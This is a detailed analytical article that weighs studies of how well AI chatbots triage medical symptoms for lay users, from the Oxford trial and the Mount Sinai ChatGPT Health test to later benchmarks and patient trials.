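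The Oxford trial gives only modest support for that advice, because its chatbot users chose the right service about as often as the control group. Most of the case for avoiding chatbots in triage has to come from the Mount Sinai test. David Shaw, a bioethicist at Maastricht University, told AFP that people should trust only reliable sources of medical information, such as the NHS. His advice fits the trial better, because many in the control group used the NHS as a source.

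Thomas Lumley, a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, wrote in *Medical chatbots* (Lumley, 2026) that the chatbots were neither better nor worse than "unaided lay people". (The word "unaided" is wrong, and it obscures that the chatbots were being compared with the NHS website.) He considered whether it was unfair to blame a chatbot for lacking facts it was never given, but pointed out that doctors, lawyers and plumbers all have to learn what to ask a non-specialist. He sees no barrier in principle to software learning to take an adequate medical history, though he wrote that chatbots "aren't there yet".

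On 21 January, before the paper came out, ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, named the use of AI chatbots in medicine the most significant health technology hazard for 2026. Scott Lucas, its vice president for device safety, told Science News that relying solely on an LLM's output is not safe, though he thinks models and users may eventually improve enough to close the communication gap. Michelle Li, who researches medical AI at Harvard, said the trial confirmed concerns the machine learning community had long discussed.

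Most coverage skipped the finding that the models often chose the wrong level of care even when they had the whole case. Danielle Bitterman of Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, told the New York Times that this is probably because models learn mainly from textbooks and case reports and see much less of the free-form decision-making that doctors learn through experience. The trial didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, teaching chatbots to ask better questions would not be enough.

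### What the companies answered

None of the three companies responded to Reuters. OpenAI replied to the New York Times, but Meta did not. In the Times article, which The Star reprinted, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the models behind ChatGPT were now significantly better at health questions than GPT-4o, which the company had phased out. The spokesperson added that internal data showed many newer models were far less likely to invent facts or make mistakes in potentially urgent situations.

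OpenAI's answer about the model doesn't directly address the trial's main finding, which was about people using one. GPT-4o was already good at naming conditions when it had the full case, yet its users did worse than the control group. Fewer errors should help, but the error rate alone doesn't show how much the person asking benefits.

OpenAI had to defend itself again in July. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* describes a lawsuit by a Florida man who claims that ChatGPT's advice delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that was also the condition in one of the trial's scenarios. He wants the court to stop ChatGPT Health from operating until independent evaluators find it safe. These are allegations, and neither this case nor Santoso's story about her mother can show how often such failures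 happen.

Asked about the lawsuit, Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice president of health products, said it is too simple to treat chatbots as "the whole story" behind people's medical decisions. She also said the company's evaluations found that its latest GPT-5 models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed, and avoided recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time.

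Those scores are impressive, but the second would still leave many false alarms because emergencies are rare. Suppose one in every 1,000 people who ask about a symptom needs emergency care. Among a million people, a chatbot that is right 99% of the time for both emergencies and non-emergencies would miss ten of the 1,000 emergencies and send about 10,000 people to hospital unnecessarily, or about ten for each person it sent correctly. The scores also measure only what the models recommend, not how well people describe their symptoms at home or whether they follow the advice.

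### Old models, missing doctors and untested tasks

Critics of chatbots say that the public is relying on an unproven tool, and polls give some support to this view. In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information. In KFF's later poll, 69% of those who used AI for health every month were confident that they could tell true health information from false in a chatbot's answers. But the Oxford participants chose among their chatbots' suggestions only slightly better than chance. Of the people who asked AI about their physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor. Many of them may not have needed one, but the poll data don't distinguish them from those who did.

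Defenders of medical chatbots can object that the trial used old models. Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior authors, told Science News that they were state of the art in late 2024, and so accurate that improving their medical knowledge would be difficult. His claim about accuracy holds for naming conditions, but the models often chose the wrong level of care even when tested without users. A newer model that is much better at choosing the level of care might help its users even if the conversations went no better.

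A second defence is that the alternative to a chatbot is often no advice. In KFF's March poll, 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a provider, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave the second reason, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. OpenAI counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital.

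OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a clinic open at those times from Monday to Friday is closed for 73% of the week. People asking at random times would produce almost the same figure.

Someone who can't see a doctor at 2am can still open a search engine or the NHS website. For that person, the Oxford control group is the right comparison, and the participants who used chatbots did no better than that group. The defence is stronger for people who would otherwise look nothing up, perhaps because they find web pages hard to read or don't know what to search for. The trial had no group like that. Lack of access doesn't show that chatbots help these people, but it is a good reason to test chatbots against what they would otherwise do.

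The third defence is that many people use chatbots for things the trial never tested, such as understanding a blood test. Another of OpenAI's examples is Rich Kaplan, a man in Seattle with a rare clotting disease, who used ChatGPT to gather studies for a successful appeal after his insurer refused to pay for a treatment. Nothing in the trial suggests that he should have used a search engine instead. But Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice* reports from OpenAI's own document that more than half of users check or explore symptoms. Insurance, which the document puts first, accounts for fewer than two million messages a week, while OpenAI counts health messages worldwide in billions.

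### Testing with users before release

Bean and colleagues recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators treat testing with human users as a foundation for evaluating these systems before any future deployment. In the press release, Mahdi compares such testing to the clinical trials that new medicines must pass. Isaac Kohane, who chairs biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School, responded to the Mount Sinai test by saying in TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* that independent evaluation "should be routine, not optional".

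An obvious objection to comparing chatbots with medicines is that chatbots change much faster. A drug stays the same for decades, whereas OpenAI had phased out GPT-4o by the time the trial made the news. But most of the delay came after the researchers had collected their data, which took under eight weeks. They paid the 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Writing the cases, building the platform and analysing the results cost much more, but a company could reuse most of that work for each new model. A test like this costs little compared with developing a chatbot that 300 million people consult about their health.

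OpenAI tests its models on more than exam questions. It says that more than 260 physicians have helped it judge answers, and its HealthBench evaluation scores replies against criteria written by physicians, including whether the model recommends urgent care when it should. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who works with the company, told reporters, according to Fierce Healthcare, that it has to test situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified". HealthBench is a better test than a licensing exam, but it scores only the reply, so a warning would get full credit even if the user ignored it.

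In *AI as a Healthcare Ally*, OpenAI also urges the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States, to clarify how consumer AI devices can win approval. It worries that the agency's traditional approach could require evidence for every potential disease, which it calls "neither feasible nor necessary". The Oxford researchers aren't asking for that. A regulator could require tests with real users and more cases than the trial's ten, perhaps a few dozen, without demanding a separate trial for every illness. It would also have to set a passing threshold, which the paper doesn't propose.

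Reuters reports that the Oxford team plans to run a similar study in other countries and languages and repeat it over time. Repeated studies would answer the complaint about old models better than any single trial can, provided the team publishes each round's results while the models it tested are still available.

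## Whether newer chatbots give better advice when tested alone

A common response to the Oxford trial is that its result is out of date. The argument has three steps:

1. Newer models give better medical advice than the three in the trial.
2. People make better decisions when the model they use gives better advice.
3. So people using today's chatbots would do better than the trial's participants did.

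Bean and colleagues call their results a "lower bound" on performance, but they leave open whether a chatbot that does better alone would also help its users more. The trial gives some reason to doubt that it would. When tested alone, GPT-4o identified the right level of care more often than Llama 3, by 16 percentage points, yet people using the two models chose the right level about equally often.

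Researchers don't need to recruit users to test whether chatbots now give better advice. The models in the Oxford trial had little room to improve at naming conditions, so any large improvement would have to come from recommending the right level of care or asking the right questions first. None of the tests described below reused the Oxford scenarios, so the evidence is indirect.

### The Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health

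In January 2026, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began testing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for health questions, days after its launch. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 responses to 60 written cases. Doctors wrote the cases as 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and the other with added objective data such as blood tests and vital signs.

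The team ran each case 16 times, changing four details. The patient was Black or white, and a man or a woman. Some prompts included a remark that played down the symptoms, and some mentioned an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance. Three doctors judged the urgency of each case independently and then agreed on an answer. For half the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The headline figures come from the other half, the "clear" cases with a single right answer:

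| Right level of care | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on moderately serious cases and badly on the mildest and most serious ones. For the mildest cases, its advice was too urgent in 34.4% of responses when the case included objective data and in 95.3% when it gave only symptoms and history, which is all that most people at home have.

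Over-triage was sometimes less serious than it sounds, because advice to see a doctor in the next few weeks counts as too urgent for these cases. In one case, a young adult had bright red rectal bleeding, which the doctors said was fine to monitor at home. ChatGPT Health recommended more care in 31 of 32 responses. Those responses were mistakes by the doctors' standard, but many people would want to tell a doctor about the bleeding.

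### The two conditions behind the 52%

The widely reported finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from the table's bottom row. That figure is based on two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. It excludes four textbook emergencies that the team added during peer review.

| Emergency | With objective data | Symptoms and history only |
| --- | --- | --- |
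| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 missed | 15 of 16 missed |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 missed | 0 of 16 missed |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 missed | 0 of 64 missed |

Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health missed 33 of 192 emergencies, or 17%, and 28 of those were asthma cases. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of how often it misses emergencies in real life, because both depend on which conditions the researchers picked.

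Healthcare Brew (2026) reported the 52% as a share of the cases that clinicians thought needed emergency attention and did not mention the textbook emergencies, but Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), says the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly. One of the journal's reviewers complained that the 16 variations made the test look larger than it was, since most of them hardly affected the advice. Repeating an asthma case 16 times gives a good idea of how ChatGPT Health handles that case but reveals little about how it handles other emergencies.

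The asthma result is still worrying. The patient was a 36-year-old who had wheezed for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. In the version that included clinical measurements, the patient's oxygen was low, their peak flow (a measure of how fast they could breathe out) was about 60% of their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide was raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues say this combination indicates impending respiratory failure. In one response, ChatGPT Health wrote that the attack "is unstable and needs prompt treatment", then recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It repeatedly cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as a reassuring sign.

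### Advice that shifted when someone played down the symptoms

The study found an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) for a shift in advice when the prompt included a remark playing down the symptoms. This applies only to the cases where the doctors accepted two levels. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 responses (13.3%) with the remark and in eight of 240 (3.3%) without it.

Calculated directly from those counts, the odds ratio is about 4.5:

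(32/208) / (8/232) ≈ 4.5

The published figure is higher because the statistical model compares responses within the same scenario. If some scenarios almost never produce a shift, the effect in the others must be larger than the overall counts suggest.

These shifts rarely led to advice that the doctors would have rejected as too relaxed, as only three of the 480 responses to these cases fell below the lower of the two accepted levels. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, ChatGPT Health under-triaged slightly less often with the remark than without it (15 of 112 responses against 20 of 112), a difference that could easily be chance. The remark influenced ChatGPT Health's advice, but there is no evidence here that it led to more missed emergencies.

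The team also tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message, which directs people to a suicide helpline, in seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. The message appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one of the highest-risk scenarios, it appeared all 16 times when the case gave only symptoms and history, but never when the researchers added blood results and vital signs. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, said in the press release that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts look more erratic than inverted, since the lowest-risk scenario produced the message in only two of 32 responses.

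### The objection to forced letters

The Mount Sinai prompts were unlike what a patient would type. They required ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, write a short explanation, choose one of four letters, and state its confidence as a percentage. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions.

In March 2026, three researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney, David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera, argued that this format caused the failures. They tested five newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own, some matching Mount Sinai's diagnoses. The models chose the right level 63.6% of the time with exam-style prompts, and 70.1% of the time with messages written as a patient might write them and no restrictions on the answer.

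The answer format made the most difference in a single asthma case, where the right answer was emergency care. GPT-5.2 chose it in four of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

This first experiment had serious limits. LLMs wrote the scenarios under a doctor's direction, and the diabetic patient was much more obviously ill than Mount Sinai's. The researchers changed the instructions and the answer format together, so they couldn't tell which one mattered. They also didn't test ChatGPT Health, which was not available in Australia.

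Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) then ran a better experiment, which overturned their general conclusion. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, they tested six models on Mount Sinai's 60 cases, without the 16 variations. An LLM rewrote each case in a patient's words while keeping every fact, and Jialei Sheng, a doctor who had not seen the models' answers, checked the rewrites. The models answered each version both with a letter and in free text. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges, assigning each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

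| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mount Sinai's | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Mount Sinai's | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

The most natural combination, a patient's wording with a free-text answer, now scored lowest. The March version's title gave the cause as "evaluation format, not model capability", and the new title adds the word "only". Fraile Navarro and colleagues explicitly withdraw their earlier suggestion that natural interaction fixes poor triage in general.

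Their explanation for the 50% is convincing. Every missed emergency in free text was scored as "within 24–48 hours". For the diabetic patient without test results, the models' typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. Mount Sinai's scale has no level for "today". The LLM judges, which had instructions to ignore such conditions, put this advice in the 24–48 hour category, although it is much closer to what the doctors wanted than that category suggests.

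The design can't fully separate the effects of scoring from differences in the advice, because the models produced new answers for each format instead of having the same answers scored twice. The emergency figures also come from only four cases. But the miss rate for the same cases can be 17% or 50% depending on the format, so neither number is a good measure of the models' medical judgment.

The right answer for the asthma case is also disputed, because Sheng did not think it needed the emergency department. That is the opinion of one doctor, who co-authored the criticism, and it doesn't outweigh the judgment of three doctors who followed published guidelines. Still, most of the 52% depends on how this one case is judged.

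Stronger models scored only slightly higher than a smaller one on the same 60 cases with the original prompts. The six models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 81.8%. ChatGPT Health, which was running on GPT-5 mini according to the Mount Sinai team's log, had scored 80.0%. A longer instruction to reason like a front-line clinician made more difference, raising GPT-5.3 Instant from 81.7% with the original prompts to 90.0%, though in a single run.

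### What the Mount Sinai team has said in reply

Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai don't appear to have published a reply to this criticism. Peer reviewers had already raised similar objections. One suggested letting the model answer freely, and another doubted that the cases resembled real patients' messages. The researchers answered that they needed standardised cases to isolate the effects of race, gender and the other details they varied.

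The Mount Sinai researchers also argued that tidy, complete cases make the task easier, so their error rates were probably "a lower bound" on those in real use. Bean and colleagues use the same phrase to make almost the opposite claim about the Oxford trial, that future results should be at least as good as the trial's.

The Mount Sinai version is plausible for people who leave out symptoms, as many Oxford participants did. But it assumes that a chatbot learns nothing more after the first message. In Fraile Navarro's free-text tests, 37% of answers asked the patient at least one question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Nobody replied to those questions, so the tests can't show whether replies would have made the final advice better or worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider a test with scripted replies the most important experiment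 that no one, including them, has yet done.

Nadkarni has not called for people to abandon these tools. He told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" when access to care is limited, and Mount Sinai plans to test updated versions.

### Old and new models on the same psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) compares chatbot generations more directly, because it includes GPT-4o from the Oxford trial alongside its successors. The test, first run in spring 2026, used 112 cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency from routine care to immediate assessment. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, a psychiatrist checked them, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned each one into a message from the patient or someone close to them.

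The 15 chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5% (95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%), each time by recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 made 14 of the 23 errors. The chatbots most often missed the case of a person with severe panic who had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 underrated its urgency, often because the person had no suicidal plan or psychosis.

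Of the chatbots' 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case needed. For cases that needed assessment within a week, the chatbots were right only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing at random among the four urgency levels.

| Model | Accuracy across all four levels | Emergencies recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 28 of 28 |
| GPT-5 | 45.5% | 28 of 28 |
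| GPT-5.4 | 42.9% | 28 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.5% | 26 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 28 of 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 28 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 27 of 28 |
| Grok-3 | 65.0% | 23 of 25 |
| Grok-4 | 71.8% | 25 of 26 |

The scores of OpenAI's models barely changed across three generations. GPT-4o already recognised every emergency, so its successors could improve only by overstating the urgency of other cases less often, which they didn't do. Google's models improved by 25 points, which is well beyond chance. A newer version may therefore be much better at this task or no better at all.

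GPT-4o had a perfect score on emergencies, but in the Oxford trial it told someone with symptoms of a brain bleed to lie down in a dark room. That user had left out that the headache came on suddenly, whereas the psychiatric messages contained every fact needed to judge the urgency and had a median length of 564 words. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot one complete message and told it not to ask follow-up questions, so their test doesn't measure how well newer models would respond when a user leaves out an important fact.

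The errors seem to come largely from caution. The chatbots were good at ranking the cases by urgency but set their thresholds for urgent care too low. When the researchers adjusted each chatbot's answers with a fixed rule, for example by treating some "urgent" answers as "within a week", average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2% without any loss in recognising emergencies. They tested the rules on reworded versions of the same cases, so the gain might shrink on new ones. If the gain holds up, developers could improve triage considerably without adding to the models' medical knowledge.

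Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreement. The researchers had 50 clinicians rate the cases independently. Two clinicians rating the same case agreed 63.1% of the time on average, and a chatbot agreed with a clinician nearly as often, 58.2% of the time. The Oxford trial has no comparable figures. Two of the authors work for Microsoft, which makes a competing health assistant and paid for the clinicians' ratings, though its Copilot products were not among the 15 chatbots.

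The 5.5% here and the 52% at Mount Sinai aren't directly comparable because the cases and products differ. Weilnhammer and colleagues also mention that OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the Mount Sinai cases. These errors all occurred in the versions without objective data.

### Harmful advice in NOHARM

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests medical advice beyond triage. It uses 100 questions that doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, edited to protect patients' privacy. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient, so a model can lose points for recommending something dangerous or for failing to recommend something important.

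The current version, with tests run up to June 2026, focuses on 20 LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was better than no advice.

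One published example contrasts an older model with a newer one. A woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of her immunotherapy drug and wanted to continue treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving the next dose with extra precautions. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling it, contacting her cancer specialist and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grading program found no errors in that answer. The researchers chose this pair to illustrate the scoring, so it isn't evidence of a general trend.

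The harm rates probably overstate the danger to a patient whose doctor reads the advice critically. The grading often counted a step as missing if the model had only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The rates could also understate the danger to the public, because a doctor had written each question and knew which facts a specialist would need.

Two further findings matter more for people at home. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice. In smaller tests where people typed the cases into the products by hand, the products also scored lower than the same systems did through the connection developers use. The two sets of tests took place up to two months apart, which may explain part of the gap. But most studies of "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" use the developers' connection, so the public may be getting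 somewhat worse advice than published scores suggest.

### Tests of models from spring and summer 2026

Hua and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 on CARE-Bench, in which patients' information arrives in stages. Given only the patient's text, GPT-5.5 took the right action 47.6% of the time, Opus 49.8% and Haiku 52.0%. With a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented, GPT-5.5 scored 56.1%, Opus 62.1% and Haiku 63.9%. Being a company's strongest model brought no clear advantage, but the differences between models with neighbouring scores are mostly within the margin of error, so the results don't show that the cheaper model is better.

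GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in eight of the 51 situations that required it, or five with the instruction. In OpenAI's own tests, its latest GPT-5 models recommended emergency care more than 99% of the time when it was needed. Both figures may be right, because "urgent" in CARE-Bench includes same-day appointments, and textbook emergencies are easier to recognise. CARE-Bench also cut answers off at about 225 words, which could lower the score of a model that puts its main recommendation last.

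Hua and colleagues reproduce the answer ChatGPT gave on 20 May 2026 to the message "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" The chatbot, running GPT-5.5, told the user to sit or lie down, sip water and eat something light. It then gave a long list of symptoms that would justify calling 911, followed by a list of common causes. It asked only in the last sentence whether the user felt faint or felt the room spinning, had eaten, or could walk steadily.

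Hua and colleagues think this buries the questions, which are the one thing the user needs to respond to. Fraile Navarro and colleagues see such conditional advice as a defensible first turn in a conversation. The answer does cover the dangerous possibilities, and someone who reads it all and replies will probably be fine. But a dizzy person may stop at the advice to sip water, and the Oxford trial gives little reason to assume that users will read through a long answer and find the part that applies to them.

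The most recent models in any of these tests are GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, which appear in *ELICITED* (2026), an interactive triage test based on health records. It uses a hospital scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent), and counts an error as severe if a model assigns a 4 or 5 to a patient recorded as a 1 or 2. Both models reported lower confidence when they made such errors, whereas the older chatbots in the psychiatric test reported high confidence in all 23 emergencies they missed. If low confidence is a real warning sign, a product could use it to send the user to a nurse or doctor before giving any advice.

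## Whether newer chatbots help when real people use them

Even if newer chatbots give better advice, people make better decisions only if they get that advice and act on it. To test whether newer chatbots help, researchers would have to give one to some people, have others use their ordinary sources, and check everyone's decisions against a right answer. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with later models. Several studies have tried chatbots with the public or with patients, but most did not measure whether people chose the right care.

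### The DeepSeek trial

The trial most similar to Oxford's ran in China from 27 April to 1 July 2025. Researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan randomly assigned adults to use either DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, or a search engine. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 6,360 participants, almost five times as many as in the Oxford trial. The researchers don't appear to have published any results.

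Each participant read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes in order of likelihood, and chose between immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and managing at home. Participants then used their assigned tool and answered again. The DeepSeek group had V3 or R1, both newer than the models in the Oxford trial. The other group could use search engines such as Baidu, Google or Bing, but not AI chatbots.

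Because participants answered twice, the researchers can see who changed their mind and in which direction, which wasn't possible in the Oxford trial. The Wuhan team also gave the same cases to DeepSeek alone, two OpenAI models and 33 experienced general physicians, so they can measure how far DeepSeek's users fell short of DeepSeek itself and how both compare with doctors.

The trial should also be more precise. If the groups were equal in size and about half the answers were right, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them would be:

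1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 3,180) ≈ 0.025

That is 2.5 percentage points, compared with 5.6 in the Oxford trial. If a chatbot's effect again varies between conditions with a standard deviation of ten points, using 48 cases adds a standard error of 1.4 points to any general conclusion, compared with 3.2 for ten cases. With both sources of error included, the margin would be just under four points, less than half the equivalent margin for the Oxford trial.

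The rules for excluding participants are a weakness. The researchers dropped people who finished too quickly, but the cutoff was three minutes for the group using Baidu search and six for the group using DeepSeek. If hasty people tend to do worse, this difference makes DeepSeek look better than it was. The researchers also excluded people who answered "don't know", which is an honest answer to a question about an unfamiliar illness.

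They registered the trial in November 2025, more than four months after the last participant finished. Unlike the Oxford team's preregistration, theirs therefore can't show that they chose their main outcomes before seeing the data.

### The German trial of Ada and ChatGPT

Until the Wuhan results appear, the best randomized comparison of two kinds of self-triage tool is still the German trial from March 2024, in which the symptom checker Ada raised laypeople's accuracy by 11 points and ChatGPT left it unchanged. ChatGPT did not yet run on GPT-4o, so the result is outdated as evidence about newer chatbots, though the contrast with Ada is still interesting.

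Kopka and colleagues had no group that thought about the case twice without advice, so a second look could have produced some of Ada's gain. But people in the ChatGPT group also took a second look and didn't improve, which makes Ada's advice the more likely cause.

It is harder to establish why Ada's advice worked better. Ada asks questions, but participants in the randomized trial never had to answer them, because three members of the research team had entered each case separately. Participants saw the majority result. They also received a small bonus for a correct final answer, which the Oxford participants apparently didn't.

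The 24 interviews that accompanied the trial suggest some reasons. People liked Ada's estimates of how many patients with such symptoms have a given condition, and several complained that ChatGPT offered no numbers. Some interviewees became confused when the advice listed many possible causes or contradicted what they had thought, and responded by choosing more urgent care. One had been fairly sure that a case wasn't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. The same tendency appeared in the randomized trial, where 39 of the 50 people who changed their answer after seeing ChatGPT's advice chose more urgent care. With Ada, 48 of the 80 who changed their answer chose less urgent care.

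The trial's figures on how often people followed good advice are inconsistent with its other results. In the Ada group, 53.2% of 301 people were right at first, so 141 were wrong, but the published rate of switching to a correct answer, 37%, is based on 170 people who were wrong and saw correct advice. The ChatGPT figures have a similar problem. They imply that 38 people switched from wrong to right on good advice and 14 from right to wrong on bad advice, which would have raised accuracy by 24 people, or eight percentage points, but accuracy fell slightly. To reconcile the switching figures with that fall, another 26 people would have had to abandon right answers, making 78 changes in all, and only 50 people changed their answers. The overall accuracy figures fit the group sizes and are probably sound, but the switching rates of 37% for Ada and 57% for ChatGPT are not very reliable.

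Ada's success also doesn't extend to symptom checkers in general. The researchers picked it because it had done well in earlier tests. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, these apps' accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%, so someone who downloads one at random could do much worse.

### PreA, a chatbot for people waiting to see a specialist

Other researchers have built chatbots for a specific job and tested them with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. It interviews patients before they see a hospital specialist, then writes the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The trial included 2,069 people at two hospitals in western China, about a fifth of whom were accompanying a patient. The researchers randomly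 assigned them to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist.

Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone, compared with 4.41 minutes for those who hadn't used it. The PreA users also rated communication with the doctor as easier, at 3.99 out of five against 3.44. They had spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot beforehand, so the process took more of their time but less of the doctor's, which is probably worthwhile in a crowded hospital.

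The specialists rated PreA's reports 3.69 out of five for helping to coordinate care, compared with 1.73 for the control group's reports. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex, and doctors would be expected to prefer a page of medical history.

The trial came closest to measuring correctness by comparing PreA's report with the specialist's notes. The two agreed on diagnosis in 66.7% of the cases examined. Outright disagreement was rare, between 2.8% and 5.7% for history, diagnosis and tests, because in most of the remaining cases the doctor had written nothing to compare. The specialists had read PreA's report before writing their notes, so this isn't an independent check. Tao and colleagues looked for signs that doctors were copying the chatbot, and found that notes on PreA's patients could not be reliably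 told apart from notes on other patients.

Even perfect agreement would only show how well PreA diagnoses. The patients had already decided to go to hospital and were about to see a specialist, so the trial could not measure whether PreA helps people make the decision that the Oxford participants faced.

### When only the patient gets the advice

Chen and colleagues offered a chatbot to some outpatients at another Chinese hospital before their appointments. It advised the patients but did not write a report for the doctor. The experiment covered more than 10,000 visits. Unusually for this field, the researchers recorded what happened at the hospital as well as what people said they would do.

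Only 17% of patients who were offered the chatbot used it. Among everyone offered it, the share who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. If the whole effect on prescriptions came from the patients who used the chatbot, its effect on them was much larger:

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points

So a chatbot can greatly change what happens to people who use it, but it is unclear whether this one changed things for the better. Some of the missing prescriptions were probably unnecessary, since overuse of antibiotics and some other medicines is well documented, but others may have been for medicines the patient needed. Chen and colleagues found no evidence of worse health in the short term and don't try to settle whether patients were better off overall.

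Patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though some of these survey estimates are imprecise. Doctors, however, found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. Patients who used PreA had become more satisfied with their visits. This may be because PreA gave the doctor the same information, while patients in the other experiment could arrive with advice that the doctor then contradicted. But the hospitals, chatbots and survey questions all differed, so this is a guess.

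### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) takes a medical history more like a doctor does. It works through five phases, from asking about the main complaint to discussing possible diagnoses, and chooses each question based on what information is still missing. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston typed their answers to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

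AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The researchers took the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit. Assessors who didn't know which answers came from AMIE rated its diagnoses and plans similar in overall quality to the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and better value for money. The clinicians had the transcript of AMIE's conversation before they saw the patient, which may have improved their diagnoses.

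These are good results for a first study with real patients, and they suggest that an LLM can get a usable medical history from an ordinary person if it asks the questions. The chatbots in the Oxford trial often failed to get one. But the newer study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same patients would have given as good an account to Gemini without the special instructions, or to a nurse with a form.

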